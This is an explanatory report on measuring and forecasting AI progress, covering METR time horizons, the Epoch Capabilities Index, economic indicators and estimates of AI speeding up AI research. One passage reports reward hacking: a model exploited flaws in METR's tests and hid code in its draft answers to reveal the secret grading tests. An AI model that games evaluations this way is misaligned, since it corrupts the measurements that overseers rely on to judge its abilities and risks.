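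The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the results give little reason to trust one group's long-range forecasts over the other's.

### A list from January 2025, checked

In January 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created Google Docs, described a slow and a fast path to AI that could cheaply replace people in 95% of economic activity. He listed signs the public could watch for. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he had trouble imagining such AI in less than four years.

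Much of the evidence for a check comes from Todd and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The latter gives METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

| Newman's sign of a fast path | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
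| Reasoning keeps improving | Yes: 94% on FrontierMath, and proofs of famous conjectures |
| The gains extend to tasks without clear right answers | Unclear: the list gives no measure |
| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably by the end of 2025 | Late: OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in February 2026 |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Probably: the 80% time horizon passed three hours in May, though it measures ability, not use |
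| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Partly: AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, against the 4% most forecasters expected |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing fast | Yes |
| AI becomes much harder to trick | Unclear: the list gives no measure |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Doubtful: no public advance clearly qualifies |

Events look much more like Newman's fast path than his slow one. On the slow path, AI would have struggled with problems that take people more than a few hours, which is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the mathematics is weaker evidence than it first seems, because both paths had AI doing well on problems with checkable answers. The fast path even included a period in which AI was superhuman at mathematics and coding but weak at jobs such as setting a research agenda. The paths differ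 most on messy tasks without clear answers, and Newman's list includes no measures for those.

The entry on breakthroughs may have been too strict. Todd finds that four methods already in use in early 2025, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, have all kept working. Either fast progress did not need a new breakthrough every year, or developers have kept some secret. Newman thought the most important sign would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it.

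The list would be much easier to score if each line had a number and a date. For example, once the figure came out, there would be little dispute about whether "AI assists at least 10% of work tasks by December 2026" had come true.

### A panel that answers again

Conditional trees record what people say would change their minds, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show what actually does, because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a planned three-year series of monthly surveys on what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

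The dated forecasts are useful because they record what people expected before an event. Without them, people could easily say afterwards that they had seen it coming. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

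Long-range views have changed much less. Panellists rate the impact they expect AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The panellists may be stubborn, or they may have sensibly judged that nine months of benchmark scores are weak evidence about 2040. Asking them in advance how much a given score would change their ratings would help to distinguish these explanations.

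An early LEAP question also shows how easily forecasts can be misinterpreted. It asked what share of panellists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and therefore that most would not. Readers spotted the error, and the institute corrected both the report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

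## What do public trackers of AI progress measure?

Public trackers of AI progress measure inputs, outputs and impacts. *Inputs* are the resources that developers use, such as chips, money and computing power. *Outputs* are what the finished systems can do. *Impacts* are what happens when people use them, for instance to jobs and productivity. Inputs usually change first, since a developer may order chips a year or more before it has a model built with them. Testers can score a model within days or weeks of its release, but productivity statistics may take years to show any effect.

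Stanford University's AI Index covers all three in an annual report, mostly by collecting other people's data. It is a good place to look up a figure, but each spring's edition mainly describes the year before. Epoch AI, METR and the testing company Artificial Analysis publish new figures throughout the year.

### Estimating the computing power behind a model

Epoch AI keeps a public database that estimates the *training compute* of AI models, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the estimate takes one line. Each parameter, an adjustable number inside the network, takes part in about six operations for every token, or fragment of text. Two of these produce the prediction and four work out how to correct it. So

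compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations.

A second estimate is based on the hardware. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Training runs of this size reach roughly 40% of that maximum, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about 16%.

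Most leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from leaks, chip purchases and comparisons with similar models. It labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to errors of up to about 3, 10 or 30 times in either direction. Between 2010 and 2024 the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold error is equivalent to about 18 months of growth. Estimates with errors that large can still show a 14-year trend, but they are too imprecise to establish that one company's new model used twice the compute of its rival's.

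Compute figures also leave out improvements in method. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that, as methods improved, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months.

### From timing people to a time horizon

The best-known measure of outputs is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It converts success rates into a task length in four steps.

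METR first measures how long each task takes people. The original 170 tasks took from one second to around 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out a certain type of file, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long.

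AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

For each agent, METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)])

The values of *h* and *β* are fitted to the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how much that probability falls with each doubling of task length.

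Suppose the fit gives *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 0.6. The agent's predicted success rate is then 92% on 15-minute tasks, 77% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. The predicted rate is 80% when *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) = ln 4, which gives a task length of 48 minutes, about a fifth of *h*. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

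The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025.

The 80% horizon adds less information than it appears to, because the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) warned in January that an agent that improves only at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

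People often misread the 50% horizon too. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

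### METR's update of November 2026

METR updated its measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Information*, puts the doubling time of the leading models' horizon at roughly 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase a year, compared with a 3.3-fold increase for a doubling time of seven months.

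The result surprised at least one well-informed forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she titled her follow-up *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
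|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

If a work week is 40 hours, the values rose 48-fold in 19 months. They therefore doubled about every 3.4 months, which fits METR's estimate well. The values are not strictly comparable, though, because METR changed its set of tasks during this period.

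Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent even if METR wouldn't want to use it. Two ratings a year apart suggest improvement, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

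Measurement is also becoming less certain. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one case, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed information about the secret tests used to mark them. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

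### Is the doubling time more reliable than the horizon?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from late November, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Including the people who tried a task and failed made the horizons 28–47% longer. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

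This is to be expected, because if METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be but would still double at the same rate. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR thinks, and the true growth would be faster than its chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Even the factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of growth at the recent pace.

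Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through most of the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent speed in those years may come from measuring progress by task length. This cannot explain the growth since then, because METR's assumption roughly holds above 30 minutes.

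A steady doubling time in the past is also weaker evidence about the future than it looks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the data. They describe past progress about equally well but give very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend and expected a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week and doubling every 3.6 months puts that milestone in spring 2027. Most of the difference comes from the doubling time, which nobody in early 2025 knew was about to change.

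### How to put many benchmarks on one scale

METR's method needs tasks that people have done against the clock, and most benchmarks have no such times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks using only the scores. It assumes that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)])

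Epoch AI chooses the values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the formula fits the scores as closely as possible. Suppose two benchmarks each have an *α* of 0.1, with difficulties of 130 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 would score 88% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, while one with a capability of 170 would score 98% and 73%. The same 20-point difference in capability adds 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 46 on the harder one.

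The formula can also compare models that have no useful test in common. A model from 2023 would score near zero on many of today's benchmarks, and today's best models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Models released between them have been tested on both, so their scores link the two sets.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the scale for all other scores. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it soon afterwards.

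Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the company runs itself, alongside models' prices and speeds. These figures are very useful for choosing between current models, but the index is less useful for following progress over several years, because the company has to replace tests as models master them, and averages of different tests are not comparable.

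### Do the scores carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, whereas real jobs involve colleagues, history and unclear goals. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference makes the best-known forecasts badly misleading, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own staff's work. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for that work at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark scores for the same models would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

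Two other sets of results support Naam's general point. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two are level on the ECI.

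Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Dividing a 40-hour horizon by those factors gives roughly two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. If that is how long the tasks would take OpenAI's own staff, OpenAI's internal figures and METR's are roughly compatible at the 50% success level.

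The 80% horizon is harder to compare because some of the work people give to an agent may be impossible as described, which Naam lists among the criticisms of the article. METR checked that a person could complete each of its original tasks. If 15% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, the task length at which the earlier agent succeeds half the time would fall from four hours to about 2 hours 40 minutes. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would fall proportionally much further, from 48 minutes to about ten. An internal horizon of 12 minutes could therefore reflect bad instructions as much as weak agents, though an employer may not care about the cause if the work isn't done.

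Naam's comparison over time is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict. As the agents improved, staff may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress, but four months of data from one company are not enough to tell.

Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar slowdown in their own data. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. A critic writing for the news site Transformer replies that these results are not independent support, because many of the task lengths in other fields are guesses, the tasks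 are also unrealistic, and developers train their models for all of them. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to Epoch AI's evidence of faster progress. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### Saturation and the missing unit

A benchmark *saturates* when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. Three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. By September 2026, benchmarks were saturating much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be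 obsolete.

METR kept its chart useful by adding longer tasks, and the ECI can incorporate new benchmarks as they appear. The main obstacle to adding longer tasks is the skilled work needed to time people on them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours, and the next set would have to be longer still. METR already estimates the times for some of its longest tasks instead of measuring them. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer questions remain too hard for the models. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

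A more basic objection is that none of these scales shows how much better one system is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts them with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170. A benchmark can rank models, but a small rise in score may represent a very large gain in ability or almost none.

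The time horizon partly avoids this problem, because an hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test. It doesn't avoid it completely, since Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Forecasters don't need equal steps to answer a question about a threshold, such as "Will an AI system complete month-long software tasks half the time by the end of 2027?" They do need them to claim that AI progress has doubled in speed. That claim is more convincing when progress accelerates at the same time on several measures with different scales.

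### Use, paid work and jobs

Anthropic's Economic Index measures what people use the company's Claude models for. A Claude model reads a large sample of conversations, so that employees don't have to read private chats, and matches each one to one of roughly 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Anthropic then calculates each task's share of conversations and adds these shares up by occupation. In the first report, from February 2025, computing and mathematical work accounted for 37% of conversations, and people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations.

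An index of Claude conversations moves within months of a new capability, much earlier than wages or output. But it covers only people who chose Claude, and a conversation about a task doesn't show whether the answer was good or saved time. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is more representative, though firms report only whether they use AI, not how much. The share of firms that report using AI also depends on the question's wording, and it jumped when the bureau widened the question in late 2025 from producing goods and services to any business function.

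Benchmarks built from paid work fall between measures of outputs and measures of impacts, because they test systems on jobs that somebody would pay for. Two of them gave very different results in the autumn of 2025. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare AI work with human work on tasks from 44 occupations, and they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer and often required several kinds of software.

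Labour statistics come last and are the hardest to attribute to AI. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. They found that employment of these workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. That autumn Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce and found no clear disruption. Both findings can be right, because a fall among the youngest workers in a few occupations would barely show in the national figures. Interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology also changed during those years, so the decline among young workers may not be due to AI.

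### Which signals are robust?

Sarma and colleagues rated six common signals for how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for capability, but not sufficient |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and the forecasters are not a representative group |
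| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | May fail if training methods change |
| Predictions of a specific date | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No consensus on how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date, so a "high" rating is less impressive than it sounds. Computing power has grown quickly for over a decade and would probably keep doing so for a while under both fast and ordinary progress. Further growth would therefore do little to show which is happening, while a sudden stop would be much more informative.

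The "high" rating for forecasts moving earlier is questionable even as a measure of independence. Experts, prediction-market traders and modellers read the same news, and may all be reacting to METR's chart. In 2025, some prominent forecasters also moved their dates later, although Sarma and colleagues reasonably point out that these dates were still much earlier than forecasts usually were five years before.

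The table has no row for AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues treat capability milestones separately because these are harder to measure. Elsewhere they recommend watching time horizons and private benchmarks, and combining several imperfect signals. Combining signals is sensible, provided they don't all come from the same few programming tests.

### When the measures disagreed about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the input measure had fallen. The output measures had risen. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about 50 minutes for a leading model from February. National employment and productivity figures showed no clear effect of AI. Depending on the measure, a forecaster could have argued that progress had stalled, sped up or made no difference.

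The compute figure was misleading because it covered only the training of a finished model. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning improved its models more per dollar than another very large pretraining run would, and it was spending heavily on experiments, which the figure left out. The company's total computing power was still growing. Anyone who uses inputs to forecast capability should therefore track a developer's total compute as well as its largest training run.

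The economic figures came too early to be informative. Employment is almost equally likely to be flat a few weeks after a release whether the model is a great advance or a small one. The time horizon was the best of the three guides to what GPT-5 could do.

The longer GDP and employment figures show no large effect from AI, the more informative they become. Todd still found no large effect in September 2026, more than a year after GPT-5 came out. Suppose this finding was 70% likely if AI's gains are mostly confined to clean, checkable tasks, and 40% likely if they extend to ordinary work. It would then favour the narrower view by a ratio of 1.75, which is enough to change a forecast a little. Success rates on messy work inside companies could provide stronger evidence sooner, if OpenAI and Google keep publishing them and others start to.

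## How could one tell that AI is speeding up AI research?

Forecasters want good data on AI research more than on most office work because AI research produces better AI. If today's systems help researchers build stronger ones, those should help even more with the next generation. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this feedback loop produces many years of progress within months. In these models, AI R&D automation comes before the rapid progress, which makes it a natural leading indicator.

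Some forecasters already rely heavily on estimates of this speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how one group changed its forecast of when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Until November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and within a week the whole group expected it to happen in 2027.

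Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use AI in their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Researchers at the leading companies often use new models before the public can. One employee described using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Nobody outside the company could have counted them. Toner and colleagues warn that a huge acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world.

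### Things a company could count

The workshop report sorts its indicators into broad measures of AI capability, tests of skills specific to AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. The signs inside companies bear most directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics, many of which only a company could collect. The table lists seven of them, plus one that Ajeya Cotra has suggested.

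| Metric | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Real research has vaguer goals, and test answers leak into training data |
| Randomised comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staff surveys | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | People misjudge their own speed |
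| Researchers' time | A shift from writing code to checking it | Less checking may mean better AI or more carelessness |
| Distribution of computing power | More chips running AI for internal work | Wasteful agents also use more chips |
| Capital share: computing as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | The share also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| Permissions given to AI | What AI may do without a person's approval | Staff may ignore the rules, or managers may relax them to keep up with rivals |
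| Code changes both written and reviewed by AI | How much code goes in without human review | Thousands of trivial fixes would raise the count |

Capital share is the easiest to misread. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 89%, even if AI hasn't taken over any tasks. Cotra's count is less open to other explanations, though it would be more informative if companies reported it separately for the code that trains their models.

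Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

Better data may not settle the argument. Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards full automation or an early plateau, because they held different assumptions about how research works. Suppose a company reported that AI now did 90% of its research tasks. One side would expect AI to take over the last 10% soon, while the other would reply that those remaining tasks limit how fast research can go. Both sides could have predicted the report, so it would be weak evidence for choosing between their views.

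### What happened when METR timed programmers

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

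The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, since the developers mostly used models from early 2025. The gap between their estimates and the measured times is more important, because staff surveys depend on such estimates.

METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that the trial's design can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and recruiting gets harder as AI becomes more useful. Others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, which removed the cases where it would have helped most. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took.

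### Surveys and agent hours

Most of the evidence companies have published is weaker than a trial. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

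If a company asks 16 people and all say no, the sample is so small that the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Researchers could all truthfully say that a model can't replace them even if it already makes them much faster. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

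By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday (Popular AI, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, 2026). The figure comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. Popular AI points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent adds a full workday even if it spends eight hours on a hopeless idea, and the figure falls if an agent learns to finish the same job in half the time.

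Counting text is even less informative. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean the median researcher made 50 times as many discoveries.

Completed tasks are a better measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast improvement, but even these numbers don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

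### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work. Writing code takes 40 of those hours, and choosing ideas, designing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues take the other 60. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes four hours and the whole project takes 64, so researchers work about 1.56 times as fast (100/64). Even if coding took no time, they would work only about 1.67 times as fast.

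Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. If labour speeds up by a factor of *L* and computing for experiments stays the same, better training methods arrive √*L* times as fast. A labour speed-up of 1.5625 therefore makes methods improve 25% faster, because the square root of 1.5625 is 1.25.

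Better methods are only part of progress, because companies also train on more chips. If each normally contributes half of the growth in capability, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, overall progress speeds up by

0.5 × √*L* + 0.5 = 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.125

Coding has become ten times as fast, and overall progress is 12.5% faster. A company could honestly report either number.

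By the same formula, √*L* must be 3 to double overall progress, so researchers would need to work nine times as fast. With slightly different assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because after months of fast progress the easy improvements have gone and the rest take more work. In the example, a ninefold speed-up means finishing the 100-hour project in 11 hours. Even if coding took no time, 60 hours of other work would remain, and AI would have to make that work more than five times as fast. So if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, either it is helping with much more than coding or this model is wrong.

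This estimate could easily be wrong. If labour counts for 70% and computing for 30%, the required speed-up falls from nine to just under five. If extra labour is nearly useless without more computing, the required speed-up could be far higher. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report working about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. These reports are weak support, because developers in METR's study got the same kind of self-report wrong.

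### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied internal data on models, computing and headcount, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

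That interval assumes one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. How much AI speeds up the researchers themselves is much less certain. If AI labour caused all of the acceleration, the formula above implies that researchers would have to work 2.6 times as fast to produce a 1.3-fold acceleration and 25 times as fast to produce a 3-fold one.

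METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues translate the 80% into a speed-up factor of about 1.7 due to AI.

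Readers can't check the guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. METR took no payment for the work, and its finding is less likely to come from wishful thinking because it surprised the team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

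### What the loss record adds

OpenAI's pretraining losses, published in November, are evidence from a second company. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the pace METR measured after February 2026, compared with more than three years at the earlier pace.

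Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should flatten the loss curve. The sevenfold steepening that Cotra and Denain found therefore suggests better methods, a sudden jump in the size of training runs, or both. But loss falls by the same amount whether a person or an AI agent found an improvement, so the curve alone can't show which of them did.

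### Other explanations for the same curves

nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late, has a further argument. If coding agents had added a new speed-up on top of the one from reinforcement learning, the best models in the industry should have accelerated twice and now be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two.

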